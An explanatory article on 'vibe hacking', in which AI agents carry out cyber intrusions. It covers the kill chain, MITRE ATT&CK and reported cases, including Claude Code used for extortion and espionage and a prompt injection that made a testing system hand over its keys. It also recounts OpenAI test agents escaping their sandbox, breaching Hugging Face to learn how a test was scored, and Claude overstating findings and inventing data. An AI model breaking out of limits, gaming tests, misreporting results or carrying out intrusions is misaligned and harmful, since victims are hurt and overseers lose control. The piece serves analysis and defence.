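# Vibe hacking: AI-run intrusions and the stages of a cyber attack

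## The stages of a cyber attack and what an AI agent is

A cyber attack is an attempt to break into computer systems to steal, alter or block what is on them. An attack on a company usually takes days or weeks and consists of many separate jobs, from picking the victim to demanding money. Until recently, a person had to do each one. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have reported intrusions in which an AI system typed commands on the victim's machines while a person set the goal, a practice now known as vibe hacking. AI does much more of the work in some parts of an attack than in others.

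### A break-in from start to finish

In an invented example, a gang wants money from Marlow Kitchens, a company that builds fitted kitchens and employs 300 people. One gang member reads Marlow's accounts, the trade press and the online profiles of its staff, and learns that the firm is profitable, that a week's stoppage would hurt it badly, and that its invoices go through a small accounts team. Other members then prepare by renting servers, registering a web address that looks like that of Marlow's timber supplier, and getting hold of a malicious program that antivirus software does not recognise.

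An accounts clerk receives an email about an overdue bill, apparently from the supplier. When she opens the attachment, it runs a program that connects her computer to the gang.

Her computer holds little worth stealing, so an intruder spends the next few days looking around. He finds a password that a technician left in a file, uses it to reach a second machine, and keeps moving between machines until he controls the account that manages the whole network. Security people call this lateral movement. He then copies out the payroll and the customer contracts, which is called exfiltration. Finally, the gang scrambles Marlow's files so that nobody can open them, demands money to unlock them, and threatens to publish the contracts if Marlow does not pay. Software that locks files like this is called ransomware.

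Leaked messages from Conti, a ransomware gang with at least 700 victims, give the best view of the people behind such an operation. In February 2022 Conti declared its support for the Russian government, and someone, allegedly a Ukrainian security researcher, responded by publishing hundreds of thousands of its internal messages. Conti had a personnel department, and Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) sorts the gang's members by occupation. Coders wrote the malware, "crypters" reworked it to make it harder to detect, and testers tried it against commercial security products. System administrators looked after servers and web addresses. Once the gang had a foothold in a victim's network, an offensive team took over and carried out the lateral movement. Its members were on call at weekends and over New Year because, if they were away, the break-in might be discovered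 before the gang got paid. Negotiators dealt with the victims for a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom.

Conti also outsourced some of the work. KELA (2022), a threat intelligence firm that studied the same messages, found that the gang used initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access to others. Extortion also required research. According to Krebs on Security (2022), Conti often set its demand as a percentage of the victim's annual revenue, and it harassed board members and investors of companies that would not negotiate. One underling told his manager that the group urgently needed subscriptions to two business databases, which list companies' earnings, insurance and executives' contact details. Conti was far larger than the average gang. In a small crew, one person may do several of these jobs, but someone still needs the skills for each.

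### The kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK

Defenders have long divided attacks into stages. The best-known division comes from three employees of the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who set it out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper of 2011. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to striking it. Their version for intrusions has seven phases:

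1. Reconnaissance: researching and selecting targets.
2. Weaponization: packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: getting it to the victim, by email for instance.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code, through a software flaw or by fooling a user.
5. Installation: planting a program that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: setting up the line back to the attacker.
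7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came for.

The phases are called a chain because an attacker has to get through every one, so a defender who blocks any of them stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues add that attackers must reuse tools and servers to keep their attacks economical, and each reuse gives defenders something to recognise. They conclude that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage. That conclusion depends on new tools being expensive, which is less certain once software can rebuild them. They also observed that malware, especially that of the skilled groups they studied, needed manual interaction. Once the malware had connected back to them, intruders had "hands on the keyboard" inside the network, doing the manual work that a model does in vibe hacking.

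The kill chain makes it hard to judge AI's part in an attack because it puts everything that happened at Marlow after the clerk's computer was hacked, which was most of the skilled work, into its last phase. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE started in 2013, divides attacks more finely. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, getting hold of passwords is a tactic, and extracting them from a computer's memory is a technique for doing so. An intrusion need not include every tactic, and ATT&CK puts them in no fixed order because attackers' aims change as they go. Conti, for instance, often broke in before choosing a victim. On an average day it had access to tens of thousands of hacked computers and then looked for those that seemed to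 be in large corporate networks.

The table sets the Marlow story against both schemes, with the people who did the equivalent work at Conti.

| Marlow break-in | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics | Who did it at Conti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Researchers |
| Preparing servers and malware | Weaponization | Resource Development | Coders, crypters, testers, system administrators |
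| Emailing the clerk | Delivery | Initial Access | Staff of email and call-centre campaigns, or outside brokers |
| Program starts and connects back | Exploitation, Installation, Command and Control | Execution, Persistence, Command and Control | Coders and system administrators, through their malware and servers |
| Moving through the network | Actions on Objectives | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | Offensive team |
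| Copying the data | Actions on Objectives | Collection, Exfiltration | Offensive team |
| Locking files, demanding money | Actions on Objectives | Impact | Offensive team, then researchers and negotiators |

Attackers can use two more tactics, Stealth (hiding their actions) and Defense Impairment (breaking the victim's security tools), at almost any point. Neither scheme has a separate stage for bargaining over a ransom.

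The current version of ATT&CK, dated October 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Older analyses count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment until April 2026.

ATT&CK describes single actions well but their coordination poorly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), three members of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, sorted a year of misuse into ATT&CK's categories. They found a category for every action they had observed, but no identifier for an AI system that chains the actions together and decides what to do next. ATT&CK's October release did add AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

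### From chatbot to agent

A volunteer at a village library has a small program that turns the list of loans into reminder letters, but it prints the wrong due date for anyone who borrowed a book in the last week of a month. She can describe the fault to a chatbot, paste in the program and get back a corrected version. If an error message appears when she runs it, she copies the message into the chat, gets another version and tries again. The model has no access to her computer, so she has to copy all the text back and forth and run each version herself.

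With an agent, she writes one sentence asking it to fix the dates. The model opens the program file, runs the program with a loan from 28 January, sees a wrong date, changes a line and runs it again. If the change breaks something else, the model reads the error message and tries another repair. It stops when the test letters are correct. An agent is a language model with tools and permission to act repeatedly towards a goal, reading the result of each step before it takes the next.

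The model is only part of an AI agent. A language model produces text and cannot open a file by itself. Other software, called scaffolding, has to recognise a request to open a file in that text, carry it out and return the contents to the model. Scaffolding also gives the model its other tools, keeps notes when a job grows too long for the model to take in at once, and keeps a list of remaining tasks. It can also divide a job among several agents, so that one repairs the dates while another checks the addresses. Guru and colleagues define scaffolding as the surrounding code and tooling that makes a model more capable. The same model can therefore do much more in one set-up than in another.

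An agentic coding tool is a ready-made AI agent for programmers. Claude Code, the one that appears most often in the public cases, runs in the terminal, the text window where a user types commands to the computer (Anthropic, 2025). The tool takes instructions in ordinary language, then writes and runs code on the user's machine.

An intruder in an unfamiliar network follows much the same loop as in the library letters example, running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. A tool that can read files and run programs for a developer can also do so for an intruder. In a September 2025 espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, Claude Code ran commands itself, whereas a chatbot would only have suggested them. But using such a tool does not make someone a vibe hacker. Of the 832 malicious accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude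 Code, and many of those users just wanted it to write malware. Accounts that used only the chat window had about the same risk scores as those that misused Claude Code.

### What the public evidence can show

Nearly everything publicly known about AI in cyber attacks comes from AI companies' records of their own users, security firms' investigations at victim organizations, or tests in simulated networks.

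An AI company can read what a user asked of its model, what the model did and what came back. No other source shows so directly who made a decision and who carried it out. The company cannot see what happens after the model's work ends, so if a user takes away finished malware, it may never learn whether anyone used it. Guru and colleagues deliberately designed their risk score to count such cases anyway. The company also does not know about attackers it fails to catch, those who use a competitor's model, or those who run a downloadable model on their own machines. It publishes only a selection of the cases it does catch. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because those had left enough detail to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, and expressly not as typical misuse.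 Such cases show that something has happened but are a poor guide to how often it happens.

Outsiders can rarely check these accounts, and a company has its own reasons for wanting to look vigilant. Other reports sometimes partly confirm them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that reached some of its targets through hotel Wi-Fi, and notes that Microsoft had reported the same method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026. Microsoft's report supports the account of the attack, but the reader still depends on Anthropic for how much of the work the AI did. An entry in ATT&CK adds less confirmation than it may seem to, because MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from public reports. MITRE's entry on the GTG-1002 campaign cites the same source for almost every technique.

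A security firm called in by a victim has the logs, the malware and the ransom note and can establish the damage, but it seldom sees the whole attack. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that most detected intrusions yield limited information about a single phase, and analysts have to reconstruct the earlier ones. Attackers choose the target and do much of the preparation on their own computers. A command also leaves much the same trace whether a person or a model issued it, so investigators often have to infer AI use from indirect signs such as speed or the style of the code.

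Defenders also have to notice the break-in. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an exercise in which authorised attackers from the US government's cybersecurity agency got deep into the networks of two organisations that run essential services. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

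Tests don't have the problem of missing records, because the testers control both the model's set-up and the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

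This is strong evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but weaker evidence about real attacks, for reasons that AISI itself lists. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team monitored the network or responded to the intrusion. The network was small, with no cloud services or real employees, so the test did not cover deceiving staff or extorting victims. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, Zorz notes that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and in the operations that Anthropic has described, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

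## What vibe hacking means

"Vibe hacking" is a play on "vibe coding", a term from programming. According to PPC Land's *vibe coding*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced that phrase in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He would tell an AI model what he wanted, run whatever code came back and "fully give in to the vibes". He thought this good enough for throwaway weekend projects. *Word* (2025), a post to the American Dialect Society's email list, mentions a Twitter account named Vibe Coding from 2009, but the words meant something else there.

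People soon disagreed about what vibe coding covered. A press article in the ADS-L post told readers that they did not need to know how to code. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was stricter. In *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what "vibe coding" means*, he insisted that the term means generating code "without caring about the code that is produced", and complained about two forthcoming books that used it more broadly. *Vibe Coding*, an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, makes a similar distinction. Many programmers now let a model write all their code but still review it, which the entry proposes calling "agentic programming", though it acknowledges that many people say "vibe coding" for both. Vibe hacking inherited the same uncertainty about whether the term refers to what the AI does or to how little the person checks.

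### The first uses of the term

LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders*, a trade press article published on 30 June 2025, defines vibe hacking as a rising wave of attacks in which AI helps both novices and experts make malware and phishing kits. It credits the definition to Matthew Gault of Wired. Under this definition, attackers might still carry out the whole intrusion themselves.

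In July, Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, used the term for the legal work of penetration testers, professionals who break into a client's systems to report the weaknesses. In their usage, vibe hacking is interactive: a tester hands tedious tasks to a language model but stays in charge. It ranges from asking a chatbot for information to overseeing a system that does much of the testing. Happe and Cito contrast it with autonomous hacking, where the model works alone, and they count the human in the loop as an important safety feature. Their definition excludes autonomous prototypes such as one that a team including Happe published in July 2023, which tried to gain higher privileges on a deliberately vulnerable computer.

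Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) used the term for more autonomous AI activity. It describes vibe hacking as "using coding agents to actively execute operations on victim networks" and credits the name to unnamed security researchers. Within two months, the term had meant AI help with making malware, supervised work by honest testers, and a model issuing commands inside a victim's network.

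By then, AI hacking had moved beyond research prototypes. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) argues that over that summer hackers showed that AI hacking worked, industry adopted it and criminals used it. One of the essay's legal examples is XBOW, an AI company that submitted more than 1,000 new security flaws in a few months to HackerOne, a platform for reporting them, and in June took first place on the platform's US leaderboard.

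Some writers use the term for manipulation through tone, which has little to do with intrusions and doesn't require an agent to run commands on anyone's network. According to aivancity, vibe hacking means steering a chatbot towards more lenient answers by changing the mood of the conversation, without openly breaking its rules. *The rise of vibe hacking*, a blog post by the security vendor Delinea, describes attackers who use AI to imitate tone and emotion so that victims trust them. Neither page is dated, so they don't show which meaning came first.

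### The GTG-2002 extortion case

Anthropic published its definition with an account of a criminal case, in which an attacker it calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. Anthropic says the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. That figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

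The attacker gave Claude Code a written guide to preferred methods. Anthropic says these were only preferences, and that Claude still made decisions about how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands.

Claude Code began by scanning thousands of the gateways that staff use to reach their employer's network from outside. It identified vulnerable ones and sorted the results by country and technology. The gang in the Marlow example picked a company before looking for a way in. GTG-2002 worked more opportunistically, and the choice of victims depended on what the scans and other public information turned up.

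During the break-ins, Claude Code mapped the victims' networks and found the most important machines, such as those that manage user accounts or hold databases. It extracted several sets of credentials and advised on gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. It also wrote malware and disguised it as ordinary software. When the first attempts to get past security software failed, it supplied new methods.

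The stolen material included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by American arms export rules. A defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution were among the victims. Claude Code went through the files and sorted them by how the attacker could make money from them.

GTG-2002 relied only on the threat of publishing stolen data and did not lock anybody's files. Claude Code read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. It then wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures and threatened trouble with its industry's regulators. For each victim it also compared several ways of making money, including blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, and extorting the individuals whose records were in it. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin,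 usually within two or three days, although another passage of Anthropic's report puts some demands above $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

At Conti, coders, an offensive team, researchers and negotiators would have done this work. Anthropic concludes that one operator with AI can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The case supports that conclusion for the range of jobs one operator can do, but it is weaker evidence about results, because the report doesn't say how much money the attacker made or how many victims' data the attacker actually held.

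Anthropic has given different accounts of how much the attacker did. Members of its staff have said that Claude ran the operation end to end. The company's November 2025 report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign said that humans were still very much directing that summer's vibe hacking operations. The August report calls the AI both a "technical consultant" and an "active operator". It describes Claude Code as providing guidance and assistance at some stages and doing the work itself at others.

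These descriptions are compatible if "end to end" refers to the range of stages and "directing" to the person who gave the orders. An AI can work on every stage of an attack while a person starts each one, checks the results and decides when to go on. Anthropic has not published how often the attacker stepped in, so outsiders cannot tell how autonomous GTG-2002 was. Anthropic is also the only source for the public account of the case, and the ransom notes and summaries it published are simulated examples.

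### Who acts and who understands

In September 2026 Anthropic again described vibe hacking, this time by criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. In Anthropic's account, operators give the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The AI examines the victim's systems, writes and runs programs, summarises what it finds and keeps trying until it has finished. Very often the operator may not understand the systems under attack and leaves the specifics to the AI.

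The 2025 definition requires only that the model act. The 2026 description adds that the person defers to the model's understanding, which brings it closer to vibe coding as Willison defines it. The programmer judges the code by whether it does what they wanted, without ever reading it, and the intruder judges the model's work the same way, without understanding the network.

A model can act for someone who fully understands the job. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group behind the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, had Claude run commands on victims' systems, collect credentials and move through networks. But the group directed this work and had designed the workflows its agents followed. Its people stepped in mainly to refine those workflows, which takes a good grasp of what the agents are doing. A penetration tester who reads and approves every command before an agent runs it defers to the model even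 less, because she could have typed the commands herself.

A person can also defer to a model that never touches the victim's network. Suppose the intruder at Marlow Kitchens has no idea how to find the payroll. He describes what is on his screen to a chatbot, copies its suggestions into the victim's computer without understanding them, and pastes the output back into the chat. He depends on the model completely, but he still runs every command. The August 2025 report describes a real case of such dependence, in which a low-skilled criminal had Claude write ransomware and then sold it to other criminals.

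The first idea, that the model acts, concerns how much of an attack AI carries out, while the second, that the person defers to it, concerns how much skill an attacker still needs. A definition that required both would exclude GTG-20006, whose agents did much of the work, just because its operators were competent. It would also be hard to apply, since logs record commands much better than what someone understood.

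A more useful definition of vibe hacking is therefore an intrusion in which a person sets the goal and an AI agent works out and carries out the steps on live systems. The person may be an expert or a beginner. GTG-2002 fits because Claude Code chose and ran many of the steps inside victims' networks, even if the attacker decided when to move on to the next victim. Some of what Happe and Cito had in mind, such as asking a chatbot for information, does not fit.

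Happe and Cito expected their distinction between vibe hacking and autonomous hacking to fade as people delegate bigger tasks to AI. Once the task is simply to hack a given system, they write, interactive and autonomous use converge. The meaning of the term changed in roughly this way between their definition in July 2025 and Anthropic's description in September 2026.

### Scanners, malware and attacks on AI

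A conventional vulnerability scanner can check thousands of machines overnight, unattended. Opportunistic criminals relied on such scans long before they had language models. A scanner acts on live systems, but it does not work out the steps of an attack, because its programmers decided in advance what it would look for and how it would handle each response.

Happe and Cito explain why this matters inside a real network, which changes as it is attacked. A failed attempt may lock an account or crash a server. A rule-based program then needs an explicit correction to its picture of the network, whereas a language model can disregard the parts that no longer hold. A model that comes across a web server while testing an office network can switch to testing websites, and it can recognise a password in an ordinary text file and try it elsewhere. The drawback of this flexibility is that the same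 system may find different routes through the same test network each time it runs.

A scanner on its own is therefore not vibe hacking, however much it automates, but an agent can use one as a human intruder would. GTG-2002's scans were part of a vibe hacking operation because Claude Code built the scanning programs and then used the results.

Malware that a model writes and a person runs also falls outside the definition. The model may have supplied the hardest part of the attack, but the person decides where the program goes and what happens next. The ransomware seller's customers could have attacked a company without using any AI during the intrusion.

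GTG-20006 is less clear-cut. Its agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. If so, they rewrote it until it was no longer detectable and prepared it for reuse. An agent that only rewrites the malware is doing a programmer's work on the attackers' own computers. If it also puts the new version onto a victim's machine, it is taking part in the intrusion. A single automated process can therefore go from writing malware to operating it without a person stepping in.

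An AI can also be the target of an attack. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor that had previously broken into hotel booking platforms, fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, a technique called prompt injection. The system then handed over its access keys for several AI providers. The victim's own AI carried out this harmful step on a live system, but it was following planted instructions and did not have to work out an attack. A person could have planted those instructions by hand.

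GTG-50020's wider campaign counts as vibe hacking for a different reason. The actor also sent agents to look for weaknesses at its targets and exploit them. It attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one successful approach to each. It was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it failed.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder used a malicious dataset to get in, stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI tools and used others to analyse a log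 of more than 17,000 events. It did not know which model was responsible, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off safeguards that normally block such work to see the most the models could do. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet.

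According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents starting on 8 July exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages and reached the internet through it. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems, running code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloading four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

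Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed to take over AISI's Zero Energy network, played a smaller part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says the models' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

In its first statement, OpenAI said the aim of the attack was to obtain the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which outside researchers examined the agents' records at OpenAI, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part,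 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's staff had given the agents hacking tasks inside a closed environment, and the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, to complete them. The agents seem to have picked the target themselves, and an expert in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* calls the attack "almost entirely self-directed". No person had set the goal of breaking into Hugging Face or any other company, so this would be an extreme example of vibe hacking only if the term meant just that a model acts.

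The incident at OpenAI was an autonomous intrusion rather than vibe hacking, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into real organisations. GTG-2002 also left the choice of victim to the AI to some extent, when it followed the results of its scans, but it did want to break into real organisations and set Claude Code to work on that. Counting the OpenAI incident as vibe hacking would make it look like evidence of what criminals do with AI.

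It is better evidence of what AI agents can do against a live company with working defences, which AISI's simulated networks could not test. OpenAI concluded that the abilities measured in such tests carry over to real systems. But criminals did not have the research model, and the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards that the tested version lacked. An attacker in July 2026 therefore could not simply have repeated the attack with OpenAI's public products.

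The incident also shows that victims can't always tell from their own evidence whether someone ordered an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed log and correctly recognised an AI agent system, but thought an attacker was running either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted downloadable one. Only OpenAI's records could show that nobody had ordered the break-in.

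## From adviser to operator: who decides and who acts

Vibe hacking can range from an agent running a single scan for a person who checks every line of the output to an agent attacking one website after another while its owner is asleep.

Misuse moved along this range within a few months in 2025, according to Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he says that in March attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbots to try to build malware and phishing messages. When Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. In September his team found GTG-1002's espionage campaign, in which Claude carried out much of the intrusion itself.

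### Four questions to ask of an intrusion

In advisory use, a model answers questions or writes text and code, and a person decides what to run and runs it. In operator use, the model itself issues commands against live systems, under a person's direction. In orchestration, an AI system also plans the sequence of steps and hands them to other agents or tools. Four questions help to tell which of these is going on:

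- Who issues the commands?
- Who picks the next step?
- Who reads the results?
- Who authorises escalation? Escalation here means a move that raises the stakes, such as going from looking at a network to breaking into it, or from reading files to copying them out.

| | Advisory use | Operator use | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the commands | Person | Model | Agents and tools, on instructions from an AI system |
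| Picks the next step | Person, perhaps on the model's advice | Person sets the task, model picks the steps within it | AI system |
| Reads the results | Person, who may paste them into a chat | Model, then the person when the task is done | AI system, which may pass a summary to a person |
| Authorises escalation | Person | Usually the person | A person at set points, or nobody once the system is running |

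At Marlow Kitchens, the intruder found a technician's password in a file. In advisory use, he asks a chatbot what such a password might open and then tries the machines himself. In operator use, he tells an agent to find out where the password works. The agent tries it across the network and reports that it opens the payroll server, and he decides whether to go in. In orchestration, he says only that he wants the payroll. A lead agent sends one agent to map the network and another to test passwords, and it uses their reports to decide what each should do next. He may or may not have told it to ask him before it copies anything.

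Because of that last choice, the answers to the other three questions don't reliably predict the answer to the fourth. A single agent with broad permissions may never stop for approval, even though a complex system of agents can be set up to stop at every serious step.

The three terms describe a particular task or system better than they describe an attacker, because one attacker can work in several ways at once. Anthropic describes two systems run by GTG-50020, the criminal actor that targeted about thirty AI companies. In one, the operator set the scope for each target, agents looked for weaknesses in parallel, and the system re-tested their findings before adding them to a report. In the other, agents tested websites and exploited the weaknesses they found on live systems without supervision.

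GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates, is an example of orchestration. A lead agent gave many other agents pieces of the reconnaissance and of the work that follows a break-in. The system stored target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could start where the last had ended. Some of the group's research and data collection continued while its members were away.

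### A system that rebuilds its own tools

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, is harder to place because people and AI agents shared the choice of the next step. The agents issued the commands, read the results and rebuilt the malware whenever a security product detected it. People had designed this cycle of checking, changing and checking again, but the agents worked out what to change each time.

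Authorisation is the difficult part. The group's members mainly refined the workflows, so it seems nobody had to approve each new version. But whoever designed the system that way had approved them all in advance. Similarly, a tenant who sets up a standing order for the rent decides once, and the bank then pays every month without asking her again.

If people fixed the sequence and the AI filled in each step, the system falls somewhere between operator use and orchestration. People can approve an AI's actions one at a time or in advance. "No human in the loop" means that nobody approves each action as it comes up, but someone may still have given approval in advance.

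### What GTG-1002 did and what its operators approved

GTG-1002 mostly used the first kind. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The investigators confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days they worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts they found and notified affected organisations.

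A person began each campaign by entering a target. Claude then examined that organisation's systems with little guidance, often while working on several other targets. It looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them. It then wrote up its findings and waited while an operator read them and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.

Inside a network, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each one gave access to. The operators reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Claude then searched databases, pulled out data and sorted it by intelligence value, but a person approved what the group would finally take. Throughout, Claude kept written records that let one operator take over from another. Anthropic found evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term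 work.

By the four questions, Claude issued the commands and first read the results, and people authorised escalation. The report is less clear about who chose the next step. One passage describes Claude as the orchestration system that divided the attack into tasks for other copies of itself. In another, Claude carried out specific technical actions while the "orchestration logic" of the surrounding framework, which people had written, tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. Some of the planning that looks like Claude's may therefore be work that people did before the campaign began.

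Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The human operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that after listing a target's systems, Claude did not continue until a person had reviewed the list. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work.

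### Working out the human share

Anthropic's best-known figure is that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, at several per second, much too fast for a person to read each reply and type the next command. The pace is good evidence that the AI was doing more than advising. It is weaker evidence of who planned the work, since a conventional scanner is also fast.

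The report does not define a unit of tactical work, so nobody can recalculate the figure. The word "tactical" also excludes much of what people did, which Anthropic describes as strategic. Anthropic separately estimates the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two estimates add up to 100 percent, but they seem to be shares of different things.

Two worked examples in the report give times, which are easier to check. In the first, Claude went from scanning a target to exploring its internal network. This took Claude 1 to 4 hours and the human operator 2 to 10 minutes. The human share is smallest if the shortest review went with the longest run:

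2 ÷ (240 + 2) = 0.8%

It is largest if the longest review went with the shortest run:

10 ÷ (60 + 10) = 14.3%

In the second example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The same calculation gives a range of 1.4% to 14.3%, so in both examples the person supplied between about 1% and 14% of the time. The extremes are not very likely, because a longer run would normally give the operator more to read. If long reviews went with long runs and short reviews with short runs, the human share was between 3% and 5%.

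A share of time is different from a share of actions or decisions. Suppose an agent works in Marlow's network for three hours and issues 597 commands. The intruder spends six minutes reading its reports and gives three approvals: to break in, to use the technician's password on the payroll server, and to copy the payroll. He has supplied about 3% of the time and 0.5% of the actions. Yet he made every decision about whether the attack would go further, and if he had refused the first request, none of the rest would have happened.

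The agent arguably made decisions too, since it chose each of its 597 commands. Counting those choices lowers the intruder's share of the decisions to 0.5% as well, so the result depends on whether choosing a file to open counts the same as choosing to rob a company.

The intruder's share of the time can also change when his control does not. If a newer model does the agent's three hours of work in 30 minutes, the intruder's six minutes rise from 3% of the total to 17%. He appears to be much more involved, although he makes the same three decisions. Likewise, an attack that looks nearly autonomous by this measure may just have used a slow model.

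None of these figures clearly includes the preparation. Klein called building the framework the hardest part of the system, and people did that work, writing the software that kept the operation in order and connected Claude to its other tools. If two programmers had spent four weeks on this, or 320 hours, that would come to more than ten hours for each of the 30 targets. The human contribution to one break-in could then exceed the AI's running time in either of Anthropic's examples. But the preparation time per target falls with each additional target, and someone who gets hold of a finished framework avoids most of the work.

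The brief reviews leave some doubt about how much the operators controlled. A person who spends two minutes on the results of several hours' work can't check much of it. Anthropic does not report how often operators rejected proposals. If they approved nearly all of them, they authorised the escalation but mostly relied on Claude's judgement. However, the false findings gave them a practical reason to check the work carefully.

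### The criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Anthropic published its account on 13 November 2025, and security researchers began criticising it almost at once, many of them for missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, noted that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that other organisations can search for in their own records, and saw nothing in it that defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who listed what such reports usually contain and found none of it in Anthropic's. The report did not name the attackers' tools or explain how a response team would recognise an AI agent in its network.

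The Stack contrasts this with the security firm Volexity's October 2025 report on UTA0388, a group believed to have links to China. Volexity did provide indicators, and it explained why it thought the group used language models. It cited the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could settle the matter.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations it has information-sharing agreements with, but did not want to release them to the general public. This answers the complaint that nobody could use the findings for defence, but it doesn't help outsiders check them. Even a full list of indicators would not settle the main claim, because it would not show who chose the commands.

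Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for more direct evidence of autonomy. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but wrote that it was still unclear how often people had to intervene, where the model hallucinated and which tasks AI had really made faster. Anthropic's approval points and time ranges are a partial answer, but a count of interventions and rejected proposals would be much better.

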